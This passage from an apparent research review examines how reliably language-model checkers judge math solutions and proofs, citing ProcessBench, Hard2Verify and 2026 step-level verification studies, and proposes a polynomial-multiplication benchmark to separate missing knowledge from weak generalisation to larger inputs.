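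Zhou and colleagues also looked at why checkers rejected correct solutions. Many checkers had worked out their own answer and compared it with the one given. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own answer. A checker that solves the whole problem again is not taking a short, local step, so the reason for trusting it more than a solver no longer applies. Some of the other rejections may have been justified, because Zhou and colleagues counted any solution with the right final answer as correct, and ProcessBench shows how often such solutions contain a wrong step.

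Recent methods try to judge proofs in small parts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks them one at a time, much as recursive models get a fresh context for each subproblem. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a similar approach on 21 research-level proofs. A model that read each proof as a whole found the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, while an agent that had to justify every step failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. This sample is too small to estimate error rates reliably, but the proofs come from mathematics well beyond the olympiad level. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a much larger comparison of 20 models as graders of olympiad proofs, still finds considerable room for improvement.

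### New mathematics or larger objects

Hard mathematics often requires new knowledge, so none of these results isolates how well a checker applies a familiar rule to unfamiliar inputs. One of the flawed proofs in Hard2Verify uses Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how multiples of an irrational number spread out. A checker that has never learned the theorem can't tell whether the proof uses it properly, even if it checks algebra well. When accuracy falls between school and olympiad problems, missing knowledge and poor coverage may both be responsible, and they require different remedies.

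Polynomials would allow a cleaner test because a program can multiply them by one fixed rule and correctly label every step at any size. Researchers could train a checker on products of polynomials with up to four terms and test it on polynomials with up to 40, while keeping the number of steps and the share of wrong steps the same. A second checker trained on all sizes would show how well the task can be done. If it stayed accurate on large polynomials and the first didn't, the cause would be the lack of large polynomials in the first checker's training data, since both would have been trained on the same multiplication rule.

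The same program could vary the other difficulties one at a time, such as by making a step depend on a line further back or merging several operations into one step. To measure the effect of missing knowledge, the researchers would keep the polynomials small and introduce an invented operation, defining it in the prompt for half of the problems. If the definition restored accuracy, the checker had lacked only knowledge of the operation.

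Parts of this design already exist. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) grades problems by how deeply their expressions are nested, but it tests solvers rather than checkers. Before VERIFY-RL training, Qwen3-1.5B solved 88% of the shallowest problems and 32% of the deepest. *VeriBound* (2026) trains checkers on steps labelled by formal verification tools, which apply the same rules to proofs of any length, and analyses how far such checkers can be trusted on other tasks.

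The wrong steps should come from models attempting the problems, with the program only labelling them. If the program inserted the errors itself, a checker could learn to spot patterns in the inserted errors, and those patterns might look the same at every size.
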